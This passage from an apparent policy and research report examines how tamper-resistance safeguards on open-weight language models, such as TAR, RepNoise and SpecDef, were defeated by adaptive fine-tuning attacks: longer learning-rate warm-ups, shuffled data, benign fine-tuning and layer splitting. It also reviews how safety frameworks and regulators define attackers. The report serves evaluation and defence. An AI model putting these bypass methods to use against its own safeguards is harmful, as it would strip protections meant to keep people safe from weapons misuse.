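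The tests of TAR used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and multiple-choice biosecurity questions from the WMDP project, on which guessing scores 25%. The original model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%. After 26 fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while the best of the other safeguards tested averaged 61.3%. TAR also reduced the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%, a large loss for a developer who wants people to use the model.

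A version of TAR meant to protect refusals did much worse. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues also found that TAR was less reliable against low-rank adapters and against some learning rates they hadn't simulated in training.

### Why small changes to the attack mattered

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025, first published in December 2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues retested TAR and an earlier safeguard called RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal representations of harmful text towards random noise. They mostly used attacks that each safeguard's developers had said it could withstand.

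Rerunning the same attack was sometimes enough to defeat a safeguard. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, with different random seeds. The developers had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third recovered only part of the lost knowledge. For all three, the best of the five new runs scored above 60%, close to the original model's score. The code for testing RepNoise had presented the training examples in a fixed order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled them, the best of five attempts made the model almost as harmful as one with no safeguard at two of the three learning rates.

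Qi and colleagues also looked at why TAR worked in some cases. During the first few steps of an attack, the gradients became so large that the updates seemed to damage the model. An attacker can avoid this with a warm-up, which starts with a very small learning rate and raises it slowly. The original tests used a warm-up of 30 steps. When Qi and colleagues extended it to 100 steps and gradually lowered the learning rate afterwards, the attack succeeded consistently.

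An attacker might not need hazardous data. With TAR, fine-tuning on ordinary biology text that the model was meant to remember brought back much of the knowledge it was meant to forget. With RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to restore much of the model's willingness to answer harmful questions. Both safeguards had apparently hidden the ability without removing it.

Some of the weakness was in the measurement. An early version of the TAR model scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions when testers used the standard format. When Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's normal chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% without any fine-tuning. TAR's developers fixed this problem in a later version, but that model became too reluctant to discuss harmless biology.

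Qi and colleagues also criticise the use of averages. Of the 28 attacks in the version of the TAR paper they examined, 20 were variations on fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two used low-rank adapters, the method that broke the safeguard. Suppose that 26 attacks leave a model at 28% and two raise it to 65%. An attacker would use one of the two that worked, so a worst-case test should report the maximum rather than the average of about 31%, which makes the safeguard look successful.

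The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues tested claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, while the current version claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

### What later tests and proofs have added

TAR and RepNoise could have been unlucky early attempts, but newer safeguards have had similar problems. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, tested ten earlier safeguards at several learning rates. They counted how many steps of fine-tuning it took to raise a model's score on the WMDP biosecurity questions above 60%. These are the results for two of the safeguards and for Llama-3.1-8B without one:

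| Learning rate | No safeguard | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 93 | Not reached in 510 | Not reached in 510 |
| 0.000005 | 30 | 40 | 126 |
| 0.000008 | 20 | 30 | 76 |
| 0.00001 | 20 | 30 | 66 |
| 0.00003 | 10 | 33 | 66 |

A tester who used only the lowest learning rate would have concluded that both safeguards held. An attacker would try several rates and find that RepNoise adds very little. TAR slows the attack by a factor of three to seven at the four higher rates, though part of that difference is because the unprotected model started closer to 60%. The attack still takes only 126 steps at the slowest of those four rates and fewer than 100 at the other three.

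All ten safeguards failed at some learning rate. Even the filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues, which had withstood about 10,000 steps in their own tests, passed 60% after about 126 steps at the highest learning rate.

#### A limit on safeguards that slow training

The same paper contains a mathematical result about why such safeguards fail. Fine-tuning moves the weights downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error. Where the surface curves sharply, a large step overshoots, so the attacker must use a lower learning rate and take more steps. Under simplifying assumptions, the number of steps needed by the fastest standard method grows with the square root of the curvature. If the defender makes the surface 10,000 times more curved, the attacker needs about 100 times as many steps.

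Rosati and Zeng's group used this to build a safeguard called SpecDef, which multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a number *α*. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs. An added layer next to each altered matrix cancels the change, so the model's answers stay the same. When *α* was 10,000, the protected version of Llama-3.1-8B broke down within about a dozen training steps at every learning rate they tried. Training methods that take curvature into account also failed to get around a sufficiently strong version.

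The researchers then worked out how to defeat their own safeguard. Suppose that *n* layers each stretch their inputs by up to *M*. An attacker can replace each of these layers with *k* layers that stretch by only

*M*^(1/*k*)

This requires at most (*k* − 1) × *n* additional layers. If *M* is 1,000,000 and *k* is 6, each new layer stretches by a factor of 10, and training can proceed at roughly its normal speed. If the defender squares *M*, the attacker only has to double *k*.

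This is the reverse of what a cryptographer wants. Doubling the length of a key squares the number of keys an attacker has to try, but squaring the strength of SpecDef only roughly doubles the number of layers the attacker has to add. Rosati and Zeng's group acknowledge that an attacker could also simply merge SpecDef's cancelling layers into the layers they compensate for.

They prove that, under standard assumptions about how networks behave, this attack works on a broad class of safeguards that slow down training. The proof doesn't rule out every safeguard. A model that never learned something may still resist, because the attacker has to supply the missing knowledge. Slowing down training can also help against people who weaken a model's safety by accident, which the researchers treat as a separate problem from stopping a motivated attacker.

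#### Other kinds of mismatch

In *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four more methods, mostly on models that generate or classify images. They changed one part of the attack at a time, using different harmful data, a different learning rate, or a version of the released model whose weights they had rescaled without altering its outputs. Each change substantially weakened the protection. In some cases the protected model relearned the forbidden skill at least as well as an unprotected one.

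Li and colleagues also let the defender prepare for some of these changes. They immunised a model against five prompts instead of one, but rewording the prompts still weakened the protection. Building the safeguard with the attacker's learning rate didn't restore the protection either. So attacks missing from defenders' simulations are only part of the problem.

Image models that imitate a painter's style differ greatly from language models that help with weapons, so these effects may not be the same size in both. But evidence from language models points in the same direction. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents BECON, a method that slows harmful fine-tuning without preventing it. Its protection weakens when the attacker raises the learning rate or trains for 20 passes over the data. Tse and colleagues cite work in which researchers broke leading unlearning methods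 by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

### The attacker knows the defence

Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have followed Auguste Kerckhoffs's rule that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A safeguard built into published weights has no key. The attacker has the whole model and can study it for as long as they like, and the developer may have described the safeguard's method in a paper.

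*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* therefore asks developers to test safeguards against adaptive attacks, which testers design with full knowledge of the safeguard. For example, if a safeguard works by disrupting ordinary gradient descent, testers should try a training method that uses different information about the error surface. The longer warm-up that Qi and colleagues used and the splitting of SpecDef's layers were both adaptive attacks, because each was designed to remove the obstacle the safeguard created.

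Keeping the method secret might help for a while if most attackers don't read the research. But if the method leaks, the developer can't replace it like an encryption key, because the developer can't change the copies of the model that people have already downloaded. Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from finding weaknesses before release.

Even when the simulated attacker is a hobbyist, it makes sense to assume a detailed understanding of the open-weight model's safeguard, because one person can work out how to defeat it and publish a script that anyone can run. Concrete security follows the same convention, in which the limit *t* covers the time an attack takes to run but not the time needed to invent it. A tester can still limit the hobbyist's computation and data. Limiting what the hobbyist knows about the safeguard is justified only if the claim expires as soon as someone publishes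 an attack.

### Why training steps are a poor unit of cost

Much of this research measures resistance in fine-tuning steps, and the budget *T* in the immunisation conditions is also a number of steps. In cryptography, a step is a basic operation that takes a roughly fixed amount of computation, but the computation in a fine-tuning step depends on how much text the attacker uses for each update.

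A claim that a safeguard "resists 500 steps" covers attacks that need very different amounts of computation. On a model with 8 billion weights, a 500-step attack that uses 8 passages of 512 tokens per step processes about 2 million tokens. One that uses 64 passages of 2,048 tokens per step processes about 66 million. The larger attack needs 32 times as much computation, roughly two hours on one H100 instead of four minutes.

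The learning rate determines how far each step moves the weights. In tests by Rosati and colleagues, TAR lasted 126 steps at one learning rate and 66 at another, and at the lowest rate it had still not failed when the test ended. Each result depends on the attacker's learning rate as well as the safeguard. A defender who reports the largest number therefore assumes an attacker who chose a bad learning rate and never changed it.

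A count of steps in a single run also leaves out the attacker's other runs. Someone who tries five learning rates with five random seeds each has trained the model 25 times, even if the successful run took only 66 steps. The extra runs use compute, though for small models rarely enough to stop anyone.

Training steps are still useful for comparing two safeguards on the same model, if the rest of the attack stays the same and each safeguard is tested at the learning rate that works best against it. For a claim about attackers, it is better to give the total computation over all runs, including failed ones, and to list the data and the number of runs separately. Testers should also report the resources the same attack needs on a version of the model without the safeguard, so that readers can see how much the safeguard adds to them.

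Qi and colleagues suggest basing such claims on the ratings used for burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that an expert with a limited set of common tools couldn't get in within 15 minutes. It specifies the attacker's skill, tools and time, and doesn't mean that nobody can ever open the safe. But a 15-minute limit is useful largely because a guard may arrive in the meantime. Nobody will interrupt an attacker who has downloaded a model, so a rating for weights has to cover the attacker's total effort.

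A claim of this kind for an invented model might read: "We ran 240 attacks using four training methods, 20,000 public papers and up to 20 H100-hours per attack. The testers knew how the safeguard worked. The highest harmful-task score among models that kept their general ability was 43, against a limit of 50. Without the safeguard, the same model reached 50 after two H100-hours. The best other open model available in October 2026 reached 47 under the same attacks." From this, a reader can see what the safeguard added, and a sceptic can see which attack to try next.

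## What safety frameworks and regulators say about the attacker

Many of the rules that govern model releases mention attackers, but few specify the attacks, data and chip hours available to them. Many large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Governments have added laws and guidance, some of which tell developers how thoroughly to test.

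### Two attackers in the same policy

Safety frameworks refer to attackers for two purposes. One is to define a dangerous level of capability, such as the point where a model gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon. The novice in this example is the threshold actor. The other is to set how much effort testers must put into eliciting the model's abilities. The attacker whose effort they must match is the elicitation actor.

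In OpenAI's gpt-oss test, the threshold actor for biology was a novice, and the elicitation actor was a skilled group with a seven-figure budget for chips. If the testers had matched the novice's effort, they might have left the model's refusals in place and scored it zero on some biology questions.

A developer can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing an alarming score because a group able to retrain the model could have hired a virologist anyway. But that group can publish the retrained weights, and a novice who downloads them may gain a great deal.

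### What twelve developers wrote

Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety frameworks as of 21 April 2026. This table shortens them:

| Developer and policy date | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, February 2025 | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | A moderately skilled person, such as one with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking |
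| Anthropic, March and April 2026 | People with basic technical backgrounds; for novel weapons, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and stronger groups | None |
| Cohere, February 2025 | None | None |
| G42, February 2025 | Someone with only introductory experience of biology | "Even a determined actor" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
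| Magic, July 2024 | A non-expert or an expert | An expert; a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of compute |
| Meta, April 2026 | From small cells with low or moderate skill to a well-resourced, highly skilled group | Expert teams, as a yardstick for how long a task takes |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | From people with a science or technical education to experts with doctorates | From low-skilled to "well-resourced and expert" |
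| NAVER, August 2024 | None | None |
| Nvidia, February 2025 | None | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with a basic technical background, experts, terrorists | "Unilateral actors", professional hackers |
| xAI, December 2025 | None | None |

Open-weight developers tend to disclose less than other companies about the attacker they assume, even though a wrong assumption would hurt them most. Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI have all published the weights of some of their models, but they describe no attacker in either field. Zhang says that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely not disclosed which attackers they have in mind.

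Magic, an American company that develops coding models, gives the most specific description of the attacker. Its policy covers models that would give an undergraduate with $1 million and three months a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, that budget would keep about 230 chips running day and night for the full three months. A tester could plan an experiment from this description, and a critic could object, for instance, that few undergraduates could keep 230 chips busy.

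Even this description doesn't specify whether the money pays for retraining the model or only for running it, or whether the undergraduate may use other AI models. The sum also needs a date and an hourly price for computing.

Several policies describe the attacker's education. Microsoft's describes an expert with a doctorate in a related field, and Amazon's describes a hacker with an undergraduate's understanding. These descriptions help testers choose participants for a trial, but they set no budget or deadline. For example, Microsoft's description would fit both a virologist with a weekend to work and one with two years and a grant.

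"Well-resourced" is harder to use because it could refer to money, staff, equipment or all three. According to Zhang, Anthropic could not confidently rule out in February 2026 that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Without figures, a reader cannot tell whether such a programme has 20 scientists or 2,000. If a later test did rule out this risk, the reader still would not know what size of programme the result covered.

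Google DeepMind argues in its policy that poor security is less of a worry for this risk, because the low- to medium-resourced actors who would gain the most help with these weapons are unlikely to be able to steal the weights at the level of RAND's OC3 groups. This argument works only for hosted models. Once a developer publishes the weights, those actors don't need to steal anything, so they go from being a minor security threat to the main concern.

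### The effort testers must match

The policies give less detail about the elicitation actor. Zhang quotes OpenAI's aim of approximating "the high end of expected elicitation by threat actors" and adapting it to the access those actors would have. Attackers have complete access to an open-weight model, so following this rule means testing it with malicious fine-tuning. But OpenAI decides what level of elicitation to expect, and the "seven figures" in its gpt-oss definition show how much discretion that gives it.

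Meta wants to simulate "competent, incentivized adversaries" whose abilities fit the way it deploys the model. It considers their costs and their access to compute, restricted materials and laboratories. These attributes are sensible and include laboratory access, which OpenAI's gpt-oss definition omits. Meta would still have to choose a level for each attribute, and it couldn't base that choice on a single type of deployment because an open model can be deployed in many ways.

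Microsoft says the resources used for elicitation should be "extrapolated out to those available to actors". This seems to let testers spend less than the attacker and estimate the rest. Suppose a model scores 40 after $50,000 of retraining, and each doubling of spending has added 3 points. An attacker with $1 million can afford about 4.3 more doublings, which would raise the score to about 53. If the developer's limit is 50, the model would pass on its measured score but fail on the extrapolated one. The estimate assumes that the trend continues, and it doesn't account for what an entirely different method would achieve.

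The Anthropic statement that Zhang quotes is about which actors its risk assessments should address, rather than how much effort its testers should make. He quotes nothing from Google DeepMind on this point. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, instead lists techniques: prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use. Such a list ensures that testers try fine-tuning but not that they try hard, since fine-tuning can mean an afternoon with a low-rank adapter or three months of reinforcement learning.

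### OpenAI's rules are changing

OpenAI's entries in the table come from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU. The new document has risk tiers for hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, the same four risks that the EU's code for developers singles out. OpenAI said the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation.

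In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) linked the decision to Astra, a new model that had come close to a critical level of hacking ability. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in the framework, which largely dated from 2023.

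OpenAI was still using the existing framework on 1 September, when it placed Astra at the Critical level for hacking. Its *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step".

This threshold no longer depends much on the user's skill. The elicitation actor matters as much as before, because somebody has to supply "the right tools and access" and pay for the model's attempts. For an open-weight model this capable, a definition of the attacker for hacking could include little about the user but would need to specify software, compute and other models very precisely.

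### The EU's code sets a standard without figures

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Gpt-oss-120b, the subject of the best-documented worst-case test of an open-weight model, probably took 3 × 10²⁴ operations or fewer to train, so the chapter might not cover it unless the European Commission designates it separately.

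The chapter requires developers who sign to use state-of-the-art elicitation, such as fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and extra computation. At a minimum, they must "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario". This comes close to legally requiring them to define an attacker. A test that used only prompts would therefore rarely be enough for a release of open weights, because the relevant actors can fine-tune.

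However, the developer writes the scenario and so chooses the actor. The *Code of Practice* asks only for "appropriate" scenarios. If a developer's scenario involves a lone student with a laptop, its testers have to match that student. The chapter lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the sources of risk to consider, but sets no level for any of them.

It is more specific about the test team. Suitable members might have a doctorate, three years of relevant work experience, or a published evaluation method. At least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests, and the team needs enough compute for long runs and repeats. An attacker may have far longer than four weeks. A strong team could match that attacker by working faster, but the developer should have to show this, for example with the password-locked models described earlier.

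The chapter gives numbers for only one attacker, the "non-state external" threat in its security rules. This threat is comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They have major existing infrastructure for cyberattacks but no prior access to the company. The definition is nearly the same as RAND's OC3 level, and it describes someone trying to steal the weights. The security duties end once the developer publishes the weights, so the document's most precise definition of an attacker stops applying when misuse of the weights becomes hardest to control.

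Other provisions fill part of the gap. Developers must add a safety margin to allow for abilities that testers may have missed and for later improvements. They must send the EU's AI Office a report on how they elicited the model's abilities and what resources their testers had. The report must also give the foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold, such as a much cheaper method of fine-tuning. The public may see only a summary, and only if the developer needs to publish one to assess or reduce the risk.

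If the risk becomes unacceptable later, the *Code of Practice* tells developers to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary. Published weights cannot be recalled, so developers have to rely more on the safety margin for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

### American guidance asks testers to measure the gap

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) deals more directly with testers who are weaker than the attacker. It is the second public draft of voluntary guidelines and cites an executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025, the same month the draft came out. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

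The draft asks developers to write threat profiles before they train a model. Each profile names the attacker, the chain of tasks leading to harm, the tasks where the model would help, and the harm itself. The same ability may need several profiles, because a criminal group and a state would use automated searches for software flaws quite differently.

During testing, developers should try to maximise the model's performance, including by fine-tuning. If an attacker could apply more effort or resources than the testers did, developers should "account for that gap when interpreting evaluation results". For tests of safeguards, the draft recommends comparing the team's expertise, resources and time with those of a relevant attacker. If the team falls short, the developer can compensate by giving it more access or by splitting a hard task into easier pieces.

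This advice is useful because it treats a mismatch as something to measure and report, but the draft sets no limit on how large the gap can be. A company could spend $20,000 on a test when the attacker it is concerned about has $2 million, acknowledge the hundredfold difference, call its results uncertain and still release the model.

An appendix on chemical and biological risks suggests three attackers who do not work for a state:

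- An organised violent group with several members, some funding and possible access to relevant facilities.
- An individual with advanced scientific expertise, such as a doctorate in a relevant field.
- A lone person or small group with limited expertise and resources.

Developers can assess each attacker's scientific expertise, time, access to materials, and ability to use AI models, including by fine-tuning them on private data. This separates knowledge of biology from skill with AI, which a worst-case test needs to do. But the three profiles don't specify any skill with AI, so a tester has to decide whether the violent group includes someone who can run reinforcement learning.

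The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft also warns that detailed threat profiles may contain sensitive information, so developers might share them only with a limited group. The institute considers broad categories of attacker and the dimensions used to assess them more suitable for publication.

The concern is reasonable for a list of biological datasets that proved especially useful, or for the steps of an attack, but much weaker for the number of GPU hours or the size of the test team. A developer could publish its figures for compute, time and skill while giving the details of its training data to a government agency. Officials could also supply realistic attacker profiles, since they may know things about terrorist groups that no company does.

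### State laws and Chinese standards define the harm

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Zhang describes it as a transparency law, and it sets no skill, budget or deadline for an attacker. It defines a catastrophe mainly by size, which must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A model could contribute, for example, by giving "expert-level assistance" with a weapon of mass destruction. The law doesn't specify who receives this assistance, although it would help a novice much more than a weapons scientist.

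New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also does not define the attacker. Under both laws, a developer could simulate a very weak attacker and still describe its testing accurately.

In China, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 recommends that developers of open models work more closely with the communities that use them. According to Tse and colleagues, its aims are stronger rules on disclosing risks, clearly defined prohibited uses and clearer security duties. These recommendations divide responsibilities between developers and users but don't define an attacker for developers to test against.

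### Compute thresholds for modified models

Some legal texts set numerical thresholds for when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's legal duties, or when a modified model comes under the law.

| Text | Threshold | Effect of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines, July 2025 | More than one-third of the compute used to train the original model | The modifier becomes a provider under the AI Act |
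| California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, costing over $10 million | The fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including the original training and later modifications | The result counts as a frontier model |

If someone modifying a model doesn't know how much compute its original training used, the EU guidelines substitute one-third of the Act's threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

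The EU threshold for becoming a regulated provider by retraining a model is one-third of the compute used to train the original. For gpt-oss-120b, that is 700,000 H100-hours, or $1.4 million at $2 an hour. The attacker in OpenAI's test could afford to cross the threshold but would be unlikely to file the paperwork. The biology start-up in METR's example, with $30 million to spend on retraining, would be far over it. The rule is more useful in that case because the start-up has a legitimate business and would probably comply.

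By a rough estimate, removing refusals takes 13 minutes on one H100, which is about three million times less compute than the legal threshold of one-third of the original training run. A tester should therefore not treat a legal threshold as the point where modification becomes dangerous.

SB 1047 came closest to turning such a number into a definition of the attacker. It would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care that neither those models nor modified copies caused severe harm. Anyone who used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune such a model would have become responsible for a new model, so the threshold roughly marked the strongest modifier the original developer had to consider. On the earlier assumptions about chip speed and price, that many operations would cost about $42 million, more than four times the top of OpenAI's seven-figure range. The bill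 would not have covered gpt-oss-120b, because it applied only to original models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million.

### The attackers in government tests

Government testers have mostly simulated weaker attackers than OpenAI did. The UK's AISI did no elicitation specific to open models in its hacking comparison, so its results apply to an attacker who runs a downloaded model with good general-purpose software and does not retrain it. This is a fair way to measure the gap between the models, but it is weak evidence about what an attacker willing to train them could do.

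In its September 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, CAISI measured how often the models complied with malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak. The attacker in that part of the evaluation is someone who prompts the models. The results are relevant to companies deciding whether to build products on these models, but the evaluation does not estimate the most harm that a modified version could do.

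These reports come out after a model's release, too late to influence whether its weights become public. They could still give the next developer a better baseline if they included a retrained version of each leading open model and the budget used to retrain it. OpenAI lacked the capacity to retrain gpt-oss's rivals.

### Stricter thresholds for open weights

Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework addresses open releases more directly than the policies in Zhang's survey. Tse and colleagues consider it necessary to test fine-tuning attacks before release. They also want testers to cover other changes, such as editing the weights directly, merging the model with others, and distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. They say auditors should have full access to the weights and the model's internal workings. Developers should retest after any important change to the training data,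 training methods, tools or form of release, so a hosted model that had passed its tests would need new ones before its weights became public.

They sort models into three zones. A developer can openly release the weights of a green model only if the risk stays broadly acceptable for "uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned variants" as well as the original. A yellow model gets a staged or restricted release. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends its release.

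Z.AI's GLM-5.3 is an example of a staged release. Vetted security partners first tested the model under controlled conditions. Z.AI then gave wider access through its own servers, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. Staging gives a developer time to correct mistakes while it still controls the model. But customers of a hosted service may never attempt the modifications that people make to downloaded weights, so a few months of hosted use without incidents can't replace a fine-tuning test.

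Applying the framework's stricter capability limit for open-weight models to the results of a worst-case test can count the same danger twice. Suppose the limit for a hosted model is 50 and malicious fine-tuning usually adds 10 points. A developer that tests only the released version should set its limit at 40 or lower. If the developer instead tests a maliciously fine-tuned version, the score already includes the effect of fine-tuning, so the limit doesn't need to be lowered to account for it.

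A limit below 50 may still make sense in the second case, because nobody can monitor the downloaded model or block its users, and the testers may have missed some ability. Tse and colleagues also want the decision to reflect how well society could withstand an attack, for example through DNA suppliers that screen their orders. They recommend an overall judgement and don't say how much lower the limit should be, so two developers could see the same score and reach opposite decisions.

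## What a test can claim for a hobbyist, a well-resourced group and a state

A test simulates one attacker, but anyone can download the released weights. A developer's claims about other attackers are therefore inferences from one result. Some of these inferences look sound but aren't.

### Which results carry over to other attackers

Here too, one attacker is at least as strong as another only if the first is at least as high as the second on every attribute. *C*(*a*) is the highest score that attacker *a* could get with the released model, and *τ* is the score that counts as dangerous.

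If the simulated attacker reaches *τ*, every attacker who is at least as strong can reach it too by copying what the testers did.

A failure to reach *τ* covers only attackers who are no stronger on any attribute, and only if the testers searched well. A score of 40 shows that *C*(*a*) is at least 40. If the testers could have missed up to *g* points, the failure is reassuring only when

40 + *g* < *τ*

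With a limit of 50, a team can make the claim if it may have missed 5 points, but not if it may have missed 15.

| The other attacker is | The simulated attacker reached the limit | The simulated attacker fell short after a good search |
|---|---|---|
| At least as strong on every attribute | Can reach it | Unknown |
| No stronger on any attribute | Unknown | Cannot reach it |
| Stronger on some, weaker on others | Unknown | Unknown |

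Many real people fit the bottom row. One example is a virologist with thirty years' experience who works alone with $5,000. A test that simulates ten engineers and scientists with $3 million doesn't show what she could do, whatever the ten achieve, because she knows more than they do but has less of everything else.

A tester can cover two such attackers at once by simulating a combined attacker *c*, who has the higher level of each attribute:

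*c*ᵢ = max(*a*ᵢ, *b*ᵢ)

If an attacker with both the virologist's knowledge and the engineers' money fails after a good search, neither the virologist nor the engineers could succeed. A success would be hard to interpret, because it may have needed both the knowledge and the money. To show that the virologist and the engineers could each succeed, testers would have to give the combined attacker the lower level of each attribute instead.

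The same reasoning applies when a profile gives a range, which Zhang allows, such as a time horizon of up to a month. A developer should test the top of every range to claim that nobody who fits the profile can reach the limit, and the bottom of every range to claim that everybody who fits it can.

Testers should have at least as much of every resource as the attacker if the result is reassuring, and no more of any resource if it is alarming. Strictly, OpenAI's gpt-oss result doesn't cover an attacker who has weaker training software than the company but two years to work. These comparisons apply to the resources the testers actually used, which may differ from the ones they wrote down.

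David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told a Canadian parliamentary committee in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This is largely because one success is enough to establish danger, whereas a claim of safety always depends on an estimate of what the testers missed.

Testers can learn more from a failure if they choose an easier task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model in February 2026, distinguishes "rule-out" tests from "rule-in" tests. A rule-out test covers an ability that a dangerous model would need, so a model that fails it is probably not dangerous. Passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. On one set of virology tasks, Anthropic treats a score below 50% as ruling out the ability it is looking for, a score above 80% as a sign of it, and anything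 in between as a reason for more testing. In a worst-case test, the most convincing evidence against danger is a strong attacker failing an easy task, and the most convincing evidence of danger is a weak attacker succeeding at a realistic one.

### One model and three attackers

In this invented example, a developer will not publish a model's weights if an attacker could use them to solve more than 50 of 100 hard problems in planning laboratory work. The unmodified model refuses most of the problems and solves 3. Testers simulate three attackers, with H100 chips priced at $3 an hour in October 2026. The last row gives each attacker's codes in Zhang's grid.

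| | Hobbyist | Well-resourced group | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One | Ten | 300 |
| Computing | $900, or 300 H100-hours | $3 million, or 1 million H100-hours | 5,000 H100s of its own |
| Time | Two weeks | Six months | Two years |
| Machine-learning skill | Follows published recipes | Builds and repairs reinforcement-learning systems | Can train a comparable model from scratch |
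| Training data | Public question sets | 20,000 papers and 5,000 exercises written by specialists | The same, plus its own unpublished research |
| Subject knowledge | An undergraduate biology course | Two people with doctorates in microbiology | Leading specialists in every relevant field |
| Laboratory | None | Rented | Large and purpose-built |
| Other tools | Web search, one closed model with its safeguards on | Search, a custom scaffold, all open models, several closed models with their safeguards on | The same, plus its own models |
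| Starting point | Weights as released | Weights as released | Weights as released |
| Codes | S4, P2, C1, I1, F1, T3 | S4, P4, C2, I2, F4, T4 | S4, P5, C5, I4, F5, T5 |

The developer's staff and some outside specialists play the hobbyist and the group. A government laboratory plays the state, because the developer has no access to unpublished state research. Each attacker also attempts the problems with the best alternative to the new model. The hobbyist and the group use an older open model, and the state uses one it trained itself.

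| Problems solved | Hobbyist | Group | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the new model | 34 | 47 | 63 |
| With the best alternative | 22 | 41 | 61 |
| Difference | 12 | 6 | 2 |

#### What the hobbyist's score supports

From the score of 34, the developer could truthfully write:

> "With published recipes, $900 of computing and two weeks, our testers got the model to solve 34 of 100 problems. This result does not cover people who download a version that someone more capable has modified."

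The best reason to simulate a hobbyist's attack is that there are so many hobbyists. The test is also cheap enough to repeat that the developer can search thoroughly and be fairly confident of the result. A hundred separate attempts would cost $90,000 in computing, 3% of the well-resourced group's budget.

But the second sentence of that claim removes much of its value, because skilled people often publish their modified weights. If the testers give the hobbyist the group's retrained model and the hobbyist solves 45 problems with it, the number a hobbyist could solve in practice is much closer to 45 than to 34. A hobbyist test should therefore start from the best modified version that someone is likely to publish.

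The claim should also cover only what the model answered, not whether an attacker could carry out the work. Zhang cites a trial from March 2026 in which novices who could use several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices limited to ordinary web search. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, access to similar models made no clear difference to how many novices completed the core tasks. Only the laboratory trial measured whether novices could do the work, although either could be cited as evidence about "novices with AI".

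#### What the group's score supports

The group came within three problems of the limit, so the developer has to word this claim more carefully:

> "Ten people with $3 million of computing and six months got the model to solve 47 of 100 problems, below the limit of 50. Another team with the same resources might do better."

The developer can't claim that a well-resourced group is unable to reach the limit of 50. Suppose the same testers recovered 90% of a known hidden ability in a practice exercise on a model. If they also found 90% of the available improvement here, where they raised the score from 3 to 47, the full improvement is about 49 points and the true maximum is about 52. The practice exercise is only a rough guide to domain training, but it is enough to make a three-point margin unconvincing. The developer should bring in a second team or treat the limit as crossed.

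The well-resourced group fits the usual concern about open weights, which is that someone who couldn't have built a model can still retrain it well. If the developer can pay for only one test, it should probably simulate this group. The group is at least as strong as the hobbyist on every attribute, so a test that convincingly shows the group failing would also cover hobbyists, including those who use what the group publishes.

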